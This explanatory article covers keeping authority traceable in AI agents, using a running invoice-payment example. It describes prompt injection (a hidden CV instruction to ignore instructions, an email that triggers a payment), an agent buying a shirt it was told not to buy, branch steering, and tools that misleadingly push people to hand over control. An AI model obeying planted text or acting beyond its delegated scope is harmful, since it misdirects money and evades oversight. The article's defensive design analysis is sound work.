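# Keeping authority traceable in AI systems: human approval and non-agentic tool use

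## What it means to trace authority in an AI system

Authority is the right to cause an effect, such as a payment. People and organisations hold it and can delegate it within limits. An AI system's action is traceable if someone can follow its authorisation back, step by step, to an identified person and to what that person permitted. When a model only writes text, any action is left to the reader. Tracing authority became a practical problem once companies connected language models to software that sends money, deletes files and changes records.

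A hypothetical firm receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month. A language model reads them and extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account. An accounts payable clerk handles anything that looks odd. The directors have authorized a finance manager to spend the firm's money, and a software connection sends payment instructions to the bank. The firm pays €8,400 to the account number on one invoice, but the account belongs to someone else, and a week later the supplier calls to ask where its money is.

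Whoever investigates will ask who wanted that payment and who permitted it, up to what amount, to which accounts and until what date. They will also ask which component sent the instruction and who answers for the loss. The bank statement helps only a little, since it shows that an instruction arrived through a login the bank recognised. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. It may fall on someone who never touched the payment, such as the finance manager, even if she was asleep when the software sent it.

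More records do not necessarily make authority easier to trace. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a shopper who tells an AI system to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The system buys one. The retailer has a record of an order from the shopper's account, the AI provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but they do not connect the charge to the task. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may also see what the software spent without seeing what the customer authorised.

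### Principals, tool calls and agents

Security engineers call any person, organisation or program a principal if its identity and authority matter to a decision about access. The finance manager is a principal, and so is the program that communicates with the bank. Lawyers use the word more narrowly in the law of agency, for the party on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent's actions bind the principal when the agent has actual authority. That authority can be express (buy these two concert tickets, up to this price) or implied (place my regular grocery order), in which case the agent has some discretion. When Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) set out these rules, courts had not yet applied them to autonomous AI systems. An investigator still needs to answer the threshold question under these rules, which is whether the agent stayed within the authority the customer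 granted.

A language model acts on the world through tool calls, which are structured requests that make software outside the model read, write, send or compute something. Developers give the model a list of tools with descriptions, the model produces a request in the required format, and a host program carries it out and returns the result. Ordinary software can therefore check or refuse a request before the host program carries it out. Calls that only read data matter too, because what the model reads in an inbox, for example, can influence its next call.

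In a fixed workflow, a programmer writes the steps in advance and the program calls the model at set points. For example, the program might fetch an invoice, use the model to extract the amount, compare it with the order, and put the result in a queue. In an agent, the model chooses its own next actions in a loop to reach a goal such as "clear this month's invoices". Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe agents as systems capable of autonomous decisions and of action "with limited human supervision". Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that conventional software has its sequence of calls fixed in code, whereas an agent creates the sequence as it runs, from text that mixes instructions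 with whatever it has just read. An auditor can read the possible paths of a fixed workflow before it runs, but has to learn an agent's path from the log afterwards.

### Who is asking, and whether they may

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines whether they may have what they ask for. A credential is data that a system accepts as evidence of identity or authority, such as a password, a key, or an access token (a string that a program presents to a service to gain access). Much of the trouble with AI systems comes from treating successful authentication as authorisation.

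*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources on the problem and arranged the principals in five layers, numbered from the person down.

| Layer | Principal | In the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human user, whose request starts the work and who is the source of legitimate authority | The finance manager, or a clerk acting within her instructions |
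| 1 | The operator, which configures the system, sets its policies and supplies its credentials | The firm |
| 2 | The orchestrating agent, which interprets the task and selects tools | A model in charge of the month's invoices, if the firm uses an agent |
| 3 | Sub-agents, which take on parts of the task | A second model that checks supplier details |
| 4 | Tool endpoints, the software that performs the operation | The inbox, the supplier register, the bank connection |

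The layers describe authority, and the system itself may be wired quite differently. Authority should narrow on the way down. It also needs the consent of both upper layers, because a user may ask for something the operator forbids, and an operator may run tools that a particular user has no right to use. The model in layer 2 proposes actions. Surapani and colleagues treat its output as an input to the authorisation decision, never as the decision itself. They describe any tool call by seven items: the chain of principals in order, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope (which actions, objects, amounts and times the delegation covers), the time and session, and evidence of where the information behind the call came from. For the missing €8,400, the bank statement shows the operation, the target, the amount and the time. The investigator still lacks the chain of principals, the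 scope and the evidence of where the information came from.

A valid credential does not show where a request began, as an invoice example from Surapani and colleagues illustrates. A user authorises an orchestrating agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains a stranger's text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool then receives a genuine credential and pays. The bank can confirm which program called, but it cannot tell that the request came from an email. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when an outsider without authority gets it to use its own. Placing such text where a model will read it is called prompt injection.

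This can happen without an attacker, though. In the shirt case, the shopper may have approved the AI provider's access to the shop weeks earlier, and the token issued that day still permits a purchase. Today's instruction not to buy is recorded only in the provider's system, which the shop cannot see. The shop can tell from the token that the shopper once gave general permission, but not whether they approved buying this shirt.

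An action can also be properly authorised but unwanted. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. Every payment falls within the budget and every merchant delivers. She argues that a signed record can prove what the customer authorised, but not that the software understood the customer. Despite this limit, tracing can show that the customer set a budget and no rule about refunds, which helps clarify what the parties disagree about.

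### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

When companies are asked who permitted an action, they often reply that there is a human in the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes three lineages of that phrase, each of which gives the person a different job.

In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm. The crew monitors the autopilot and takes over when something goes wrong, which requires vigilance and well-practised skills. In the debate over autonomous weapons, which Mitchell and colleagues trace through Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* among other works, the person authorises a consequential act. The machine may find the target, but a human must order the use of force. In machine learning, the person teaches. An annotator labels the examples on which the model's predictions are least certain, and those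 labels are used to improve the model. The annotator's absence would delay training but would not stop any payments.

Suppose the invoice firm's software contract promises a human in the loop. The finance manager will probably take this to mean that no payment goes out without her approval. The vendor may, without lying, mean that a clerk can watch a screen and press stop, or merely that staff corrections go into the next round of training. Mitchell and colleagues add that the ordinary user of an agent is now expected to do all three jobs, authorising actions, watching for harm and supplying training data, while also trying to get some work done.

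Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose separating these cases by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process cannot produce its output without the person's contribution, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the output appears anyway and the person can only prevent or change it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. For example, a finance manager is in the loop if a payment waits for her signature, but on the loop if it goes out at five o'clock unless she objects, however closely she watches. In the strict sense, then, a system has a human in the loop when a specified action cannot happen until a person decides on it.

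The word "specified" matters because the same person can be a gate for one action and a switch, or nothing at all, for another. If the finance manager must sign every payment but the model can change account numbers in the supplier register on its own, she may sign a payment to a familiar supplier and send the money to a stranger. The test also doesn't show whether she read what she signed. Baum and Laux state that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient, because the person also needs the information, capacity and authority to use that position.

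Some companies have built the strict version. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants but requires a person to approve every purchase. Wagman thinks this will not last and should not, because an agent that needs approval each time is just "a faster checkout button". She may be right about shopping, but once people approve instructions instead of individual purchases, an investigator can no longer point to a person's approval of a specific payment and has to work out whether an earlier, vaguer approval covered it.

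Offices used this kind of gate long before they had AI. One employee prepares a transaction and another releases it, so that neither can move money alone. Auditors call this segregation of duties. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, emphasizes controls that act before an error occurs and includes segregation of duties among the control activities that managers must design. The invoice firm could have the model prepare payments instead of an employee. But if a payment is bad, the firm can't question the model or hold it to account in any useful sense, as it could with a clerk.

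### How growth breaks the trail

At 2,000 payments a month, a reviewer who spends all 160 working hours on approvals has just under five minutes for each, which is tolerable. If the firm switches to an agent that makes five tool calls per invoice (to look up the supplier, find the order, check the account, update the ledger and pay), the reviewer has 10,000 calls to read and less than a minute for each. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who face intermediate actions and outputs that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns of the result, which it calls consent fatigue. People click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving, much as people give in to attackers who flood their phones with login prompts. The log then names an approver for every action, including many that the approver never considered.

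Growth also puts more steps between the person and the effect. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Each connection is another place where a restriction can be lost, as the read-only limit was in their invoice case. *HDP* (2026), a proposal for signed records of human delegation, describes the original human authorisation as progressively disconnected from the final action as one agent passes work to another. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the more sweeping claim that when a third agent acts on the word of a second, the question of who authorised the action has "no answer in any production system". Researchers have designed credentials that record the whole chain of delegation and narrow the permissions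 at each step, so the obstacle is at least partly adoption. Booth and colleagues, writing for NIST in February 2026, were still asking how to bind an agent's actions back to a human authorisation.

Shared credentials make authority especially hard to trace. Giving an agent one's own password is quick, but the records then attribute the agent's actions to the person. The static keys that many programs use to call a service are no better. As NIST points out, they do not prove identity: anyone or anything that has the key can use it, and keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Employees also set up agents that their organisation has never registered, and the service an agent calls may receive only a generic key. If a clerk and three programs at the invoice firm all use one bank key, the bank's log for the €8,400 payment won't show which of the four sent it or who permitted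 it.

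## Choosing between a fixed workflow and an agent

When programs share a bank key, a firm can't tell from the key which one sent a payment. The usual fix is to give each program its own key. If a program contains a language model, the firm should first ask whether that program needs a key at all, which depends on whether the model chooses the program's steps. It is best to decide this before designing an approval screen or a log, because both must cover every action the model can start.

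### From a single call to an agent

The simplest design is a single call. A program sends the model an invoice and gets back text or a label such as "duplicate", and nothing more happens until a person or another program uses the answer. A fixed workflow runs several such calls in a preset sequence, while in an agent the model chooses the sequence. In a design between these two, the model may propose a tool call, such as looking up an order, but separate code decides whether to run it and what happens afterwards.

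| Design | Who chooses the next step | Who holds the credentials | What survives between calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | The person or program that made the call | The same person or program | Nothing, unless the caller saves it |
| Fixed workflow | Code written in advance, which may branch on the model's answer | The workflow program | Values the programmer chose to store |
| Proposed tool calls | The model suggests a step, and other code or a person accepts or drops it | The program that runs accepted calls | The proposal, and any result the program sends back |
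| Agent with live tools | The model | The software around the model, which uses them whenever the model calls a tool | The goal, the history of earlier steps, and often the agent's own notes |

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scale in terms of code. At the lowest level, a program prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the output decides which branch of an if-statement runs, which function is called and with what arguments, and whether a loop continues. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it. The paper found that vendors use the word "agent" for everything from single-step question-and-answer systems to multi-step customer support, so buyers can learn very little from seeing it on a product page.

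The choice is about the system around the model, because the same model can label invoices in a workflow or run an agent. Whether researchers could build a capable model with no goals of its own is a separate question.

### How fixed steps limit a model

In a fixed workflow, code can restrict the model to a closed set of answers. If the permitted labels are "match", "mismatch", "duplicate" and "unreadable", the program discards a reply of "pay this at once" as an error. The model also has no credentials to log in to the bank, so it cannot carry out a payment instruction even if it writes one.

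In a fixed workflow, the model runs only when the program calls it and stops when it has answered. It doesn't carry a goal from one call to the next. If a payment is refused, a model that only labels invoices has no unfinished task to return to, but an agent told to clear the month's invoices may retry, split the amount or look for another tool that can pay.

Ordinary code has to enforce all of this. A model prompted to return one of four labels can still return something else, so the code has to check the output and reject anything other than those labels.

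A fixed workflow usually has far fewer possible paths than an agent. If a workflow calls the model three times and permits four labels each time, there are 4³ = 64 combinations, so a reviewer can list them all in a spreadsheet and mark the ones that end in a payment. An agent that chooses among 20 tools for 15 steps has 20¹⁵ possible sequences, about 3.3 × 10¹⁹, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. A computer that checked a billion sequences every second would need about a thousand years. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2026 that testers cannot list every action sequence and every failure in advance, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions.

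These numbers overstate the contrast somewhat. Most of the agent's sequences are harmless, and if 19 of the tools only read data, a reviewer can concentrate on the twentieth. The 64 paths cover only labels. An invoice also contains an amount and an account number, which can take almost any value, and a fraudster who can change the account number can do so within one of the 64 paths. A short list of paths lets someone review the order of the steps, but the values passed between steps need separate checks.

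### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model will read, can affect even a system that only assigns scores. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

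Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection after the language of database queries. Attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model doesn't separate the two. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection.

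Developers can still make prompt injection harder, for example by marking outside text as data or by training models to give priority to their real instructions, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks by adapting their attacks to each defence. David C recommends putting more effort into safeguards that do not depend on a language model, and passes on a rule from an online discussion: while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person has. An unknown supplier has no right to send payments from the firm's account, so a model reading that supplier's invoice should not be able to either.

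### Designs between the two

A firm can get more flexibility than a fixed workflow offers without giving a model live tools. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they ask what useful work a restricted agent can do.

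The most restrictive of these designs is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the result, so the result cannot influence it. In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it sees any results. For example, if asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email one fixed address. Hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add a step or a recipient, though it can change what the email says. In code-then-execute, the model writes the plan as a short program, which can include conditions and calls to other models.

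Other designs separate reading untrusted text from acting. In the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. A second, quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. If the second model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it under a placeholder name. The planning model can then request an email using only the placeholder, and the software fills in the address before sending it.

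Map-reduce is a simpler version for batches of documents, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with invoices. An assistant must find this month's invoices and email their contents to the accounting department. If one model does everything, instructions in a malicious file can make it read other files and send them to a stranger. The safer version uses a separate model call for each file, and each call may return only yes or no. At worst, a malicious file is then counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by writing a fake invoice. The sixth pattern, context minimisation, deletes the user's prompt once the system has turned it into a database query, so a trick in the prompt cannot affect the wording of the reply.

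Restricting a model to a small set of answers limits how much an outsider can influence. A choice among four labels carries two bits of information, so someone who completely controlled the model in the earlier workflow would have six bits, enough only to pick one of the 64 paths. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a security system called FIDES that can let such small answers through its checks for this reason. The FIDES developers left this option off in their own evaluation.

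The timing of tool restrictions matters too. Dongol compares an agent that follows a fixed plan with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and monitoring software, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. A leak counts against the agent only if the twin would not also have it. Dongol's computer-checked proof shows that such added leaks are impossible if, by the first untrusted read, the monitor has withdrawn every tool an injection could call, and it never restores any of them. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the points at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. If the monitor withdraws the tools only after the agent has read an untrusted email, an injected call can run in between.

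The guarantee limits what an assistant can do. An assistant cannot reply to an email it has read if the monitor has withdrawn the sending tool. A monitor that refused every call would pass Dongol's test perfectly, though the assistant could then use no tools. The theorem also covers only data leaks. It does not cover an injected payment that reveals nothing, although the monitor can still prevent one by withdrawing the payment tool. Nor does it apply to agents whose model chooses every call, because without a plan there is no twin to compare them with.

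A fixed plan reduces a system's usefulness more for some tasks than for others. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss, since the content of a message should rarely determine which actions come next. Operating a computer through its screen is much harder to plan in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a complete branching plan before any model saw the screen. A second model then looked at the screen to answer questions in the plan, such as whether a cookie banner was visible. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

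Even when a firm fixes a plan in advance, the plan may be too large to review in full. Plans for computer use averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for a benchmark in which agents use well-defined tools. Forty two-way branches create only 41 paths if each branch adds one path, but up to 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, if the branches follow one another and every combination can occur.

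An outsider can also use misleading content to make a run take the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends fixed plans to several agents that call one another, but untrusted data can still determine which existing branch runs, though it cannot add new ones. A designer should therefore assume that an outsider can choose any branch that depends on outside text, and should check what each of those branches does.

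### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and also mentions the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers now use. For AI agents, it adopts the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which is based on the role left to the user.

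At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user and the agent plan and do the work together, and the user can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant who gives advice while the agent leads. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent turns to them only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

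Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They treat this as a choice, since developers can require even a highly capable agent to ask before every step. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. A program that runs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy but can hardly harm anyone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the two properties separate five-level scales. It groups reversibility with agency because whether anyone can undo a payment depends on the payment, regardless of who approved it.

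A buyer who hears that a product is "level 4" should therefore ask what tools it has and whose scale the vendor is using. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews an older scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the "consultant" and contributes only when a person invokes it. In Feng's scale, the human is the consultant while the agent runs the job.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

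Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They reviewed products, surveys, case studies and research, and considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety. They found that some benefits, such as efficiency and help for people who need it, can grow with autonomy. But the risks grew as users gave up control, and they saw no clear benefit in making agents fully autonomous. Short of full autonomy, developers control what code the agent can reach and can, for example, block its contact with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can open security holes that its developers did not foresee. They also cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

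The paper argues from cases and reasoning and does not measure accident rates at each level, so it supports caution better than it supports any exact boundary. Its boundary is also awkward. The paper defines a fully autonomous system as one that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", but the top level of its scale mentions only creating and executing new code, which a coding assistant in a sealed test environment does routinely. An agent with 20 fixed tools, including one that makes payments, is a level lower, yet it could still empty a bank account, a danger the paper describes.

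Others disagree about how far the prohibition should go. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) objects only to deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings at this stage of development. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases but allow exceptions, such as a closed environment or material so complex that a person's interventions make the result worse. Some researchers want full autonomy because they hope artificial general intelligence would help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

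*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) answers the paper directly. It defends agents that act within a delegated scope, use authenticated credentials and owe duties of loyalty to their users. This is a good case for bounded agents, but it mostly doesn't answer the objection to unbounded ones. Pattison and colleagues add that investment in agents is already so large that the question is no longer quite whether to build them. They may be right that agents will be built, but that doesn't show that building them is wise.

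The 2025 paper recommends semi-autonomous systems under some human control. Two of the four people who wrote it have since argued, in the 2026 paper with Passi, that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs. If they are right, adding a supervisor to an agent improves safety less than it seems to, and there is more reason to choose a design in which code limits the model even when nobody is paying attention.

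### Where a fixed workflow still fails

A workflow without an agent can still pay the wrong invoice. If the model labels a fake invoice "match" and the next line of code pays every invoice with that label, the program sends the money through steps that the reviewer approved. The model can cause this loss without having credentials because the program uses its own to act on the model's label.

Commands that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is only allowed to find and move files, which is enough to locate confidential documents and put them on a public network drive.

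A chain of workflows can turn into an agent without anyone deciding to build one. Suppose the invoice firm adds a step that emails the supplier a question, written by the model, whenever an invoice doesn't match. The supplier's reply arrives in the inbox and starts the workflow again. Later someone adds a notes field so that the model can see what happened last time. The system now has a loop, a memory and, in effect, the goal of continuing until the invoice matches. Five rounds through 64 paths give about a billion possible combinations (64⁵), without counting differences in what the emails say. Nobody may have reviewed the system as a whole, because each addition looked small.

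### Telling which kind of system one has

A few checks will show whether a product is a fixed workflow or an agent, whatever it is called. Before the system runs, someone should try to draw every path it could take, including loops back to the start. If they can't finish the drawing, the firm should treat the system as an agent. It also helps to leave the system alone overnight with no new work and see whether it does anything. An engineer can then clear everything the model has stored and see whether its next action changes. If it does, the review has to cover that memory too.

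The most revealing test is to replace the model's output with the worst answers the program would accept. For each model call, a tester picks the permitted label or value that would do the most damage and follows it until it causes an effect or a check stops it. The tester doesn't need to judge how good the model is. The tester should also find every place where the system stores a credential and work out whether the model's output can reach it unchecked.

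Feng and colleagues propose a test of autonomy in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a person then gives it increasing help until it succeeds often enough. The test measures how much help an agent needs but not what it could do without permission, so for tracing authority it can only supplement the other checks.

The firm can write down the steps for most of its 2,000 invoices in advance, so it should use a fixed workflow for those. One model call identifies the type of document, another compares the invoice with the order, and a third suggests where to send it. Each call must choose from four labels. The model also extracts the amount and the account number, which are not limited to a fixed set of values. Code compares the amount with the order and the account with the supplier register, and sends any mismatch to the clerk. A separate program holds the bank key and pays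 only accounts in the register, which the model cannot edit.

If the model gave the worst permitted answer at every step, this system could still put forward for payment a duplicate invoice or one for goods that never arrived. But it could not have sent €8,400 to an account number that appeared only on the invoice. With disputed invoices, the next place to look depends on what was in the last document, so the firm might reasonably use an agent that can search orders, contracts and old correspondence. This would be reasonable only if the agent had no tool that pays, sends messages or changes records, and its findings went to the clerk.

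## Can AI without goals of its own do the work?

The invoice firm can use a fixed workflow because someone can write down most of the steps in advance, which nobody can do for developing a drug or planning a factory. For about fifteen years, researchers have argued over whether an AI system could do such work by only answering questions, while people take the actions. Some critics think such a system would lose out to agents, and others think it would turn into an agent as it became more capable.

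### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In his description, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can make the software report its results instead of acting on them. Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all existing software, and that it should be the default picture of how highly advanced AI would work.

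Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the proposal at length and argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. One is economic, because keeping a human in the process limits its speed. In high-frequency trading, if a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, better software can at most double the speed. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. At the invoice firm, if the software takes one minute per invoice and the clerk takes four, h is 4/5, so even instant software would make the process only 1.25 times as fast. Removing the clerk would make it five times as fast.

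Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The economic argument is strongest where seconds matter. Most invoices are due in weeks, so a four-minute check costs the firm a clerk's wages but doesn't make a payment late. Speed also brings risks. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software went wrong, as a case where people have difficulty finding the problem and stepping in before losses mount.

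Gwern's other reason is that agents will also give better answers, because they can choose their own data, experiments and computation. Suppose a model has to learn the amount above which a manager wants to see an invoice, and the limit is between €0 and €1,000. If the model can ask about any amount, it can halve the range with each question and find the limit to the nearest euro in ten questions. With examples drawn at random, it would need something like a thousand. In simple problems such as this, choosing examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

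Gwern finds similar gains throughout machine learning. A neural network can concentrate its computation on the difficult parts of an input, and software can search for better network designs. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match a tool, since it can decline to act, but this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act.

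These examples don't fully support the conclusion, because most of the choices Gwern lists take place inside a computer. Reading part of an invoice twice doesn't enable a network to pay it, and AlphaGo's practice games affected only a simulated board. Cases are harder when someone has to act to find something out, for example by testing a drug on patients. A person could run the test at the system's suggestion, but that takes time, so the economic argument applies again.

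Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, pointed out a different problem. A tool's best plan may be to make the tool an agent, even if it has no desire for power. Suppose the finance manager asks for the cheapest way to pay every invoice on time. Having a clerk check each payment adds wages and delays, so a system that ranks plans correctly by cost will prefer to give the software the bank key. Gwern also cites Armstrong's warning that the summary a person reads may leave out an important drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light. The finance manager could then give up her control over payments without realising it.

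### Separating the roles

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Role Architectures* (2023) that researchers were wrong to assume that highly capable AI would take the form of an agent with lasting goals. He points to language models, which in their first stage of training learn only to predict the next token of a text. In this stage, a model doesn't take actions and observe their results, and the training objective gives it no reason to prefer one state of the world to another.

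In Drexler's open agency model, AI systems with separate roles propose plans, evaluate them and carry them out, while people choose among the plans. Each model does a limited task and by default keeps no memory of it. Such a model can still help with long projects, because writing a ten-year plan is a short task. The systems carry out a plan in small steps, and people can review and revise it along the way.

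Drexler argues that a company can separate the roles at little extra cost even if it uses one capable model for all of them, because each role often needs only a different prompt. Additional checks use computing time, whereas a human organisation would have to pay more salaries.

This partly answers Gwern's economic argument, because people who only choose between plans add little to the total time. A director who spends a day choosing a design for a warehouse that takes a year to build adds less than 0.3% to the schedule. But she has less control over the design. If she picks one of eight designs, she supplies three bits of information about what she wants, and the rest of the design comes from the system that wrote it. She can have more influence by sending designs back with comments, but that takes longer.

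Drexler doesn't claim that language models are safe by nature, since they can play any character in their training text, including AI systems that deceive people and seek power. People also keep and spread the systems they find appealing, which favours models that influence their users, even if nobody intended this. He compares them to domesticated species, which include harmful crops like tobacco as well as useful ones like corn. He proposes limiting how much depends on any one proposal, evaluation or action, so that a model can be useful even if it occasionally makes serious mistakes. But if one model both writes and evaluates the plans, it may miss its own mistakes, so the person choosing between them also needs information from another source.

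### The parts of agency

Drexler's proposal depends on the idea that having goals, planning, being aware of one's own situation and being able to act are separate components of agency, and that a system can have some without the others.

| System | Goals | Planning | Awareness of its situation | Capacity to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | To win | Yes | None beyond the game | Moves on the board |
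| Model that labels invoices | None | None | None | None |
| Model that drafts a payment schedule | Only what the request states | Yes | Only what the request contains | None |
| Program that holds the bank key | None | None | None | Payments |
| Agent told to clear the month's invoices | To finish the job | Yes | From its notes and tool results | Whatever its tools allow |

With the decomposition, a designer can see where a person or a check could interrupt the process. But parts that aren't agents can still form an agent when combined, as happened when the invoice workflow gained a loop and a memory. A buyer therefore learns little from a claim that an AI component is non-agentic without knowing what the component is connected to.

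### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, leads the most detailed attempt to design a powerful AI system without goals, which he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three pillars. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a program trained only to estimate probabilities accurately has no such preference. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

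Bengio and colleagues argue that to escape human control, an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so removing any one of them would prevent most such dangers. Their Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can only report probabilities. They restrict both goals and actions because agency comes in degrees and they want a second safeguard in case the first is incomplete. The system keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

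The 2025 paper offers a way to choose experiments without an agent. The system keeps many competing theories that fit the data and calculates which experiment would narrow them down the most. People run the experiment and add the result to the data. This is the method that found the manager's limit in ten questions, except that here a person asks the questions. The paper also uses AlphaGo to argue that a system with a good model of the world may need little real data. The rules of Go fit on about a page of code, and the program learned from games it generated from them. This is a fair point about data, but a program trained to win at Go is goal-directed by the paper's own definition.

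*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central component more precisely. The predictor receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training data distinguish what people said from what is true. For example, a line from the Flat Earth Society's website is recorded as a claim the society made in 2025, while direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs are recorded as facts.

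An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so it may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. The predictor instead has to explain why someone wrote the text, and one possible explanation is always that what they wrote is true. A second trained model, the explainer, suggests other explanations, and the predictor estimates how likely each is.

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities one gets by starting with a very broad range of explanations, giving simpler ones more weight, and then adjusting the weights by how well each explanation fits the data. The predictor can only approximate the posterior, but the posterior has one answer to any consistent question, so the target leaves no room to choose an answer because of the effects it would have.

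Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Developers can't choose between saved versions of the model by checking which did better in use, because this might favour a version that had influenced events. The predictor can still learn to predict the consequences of its own answers, and developers can add what they later observe to the training data for a new model.

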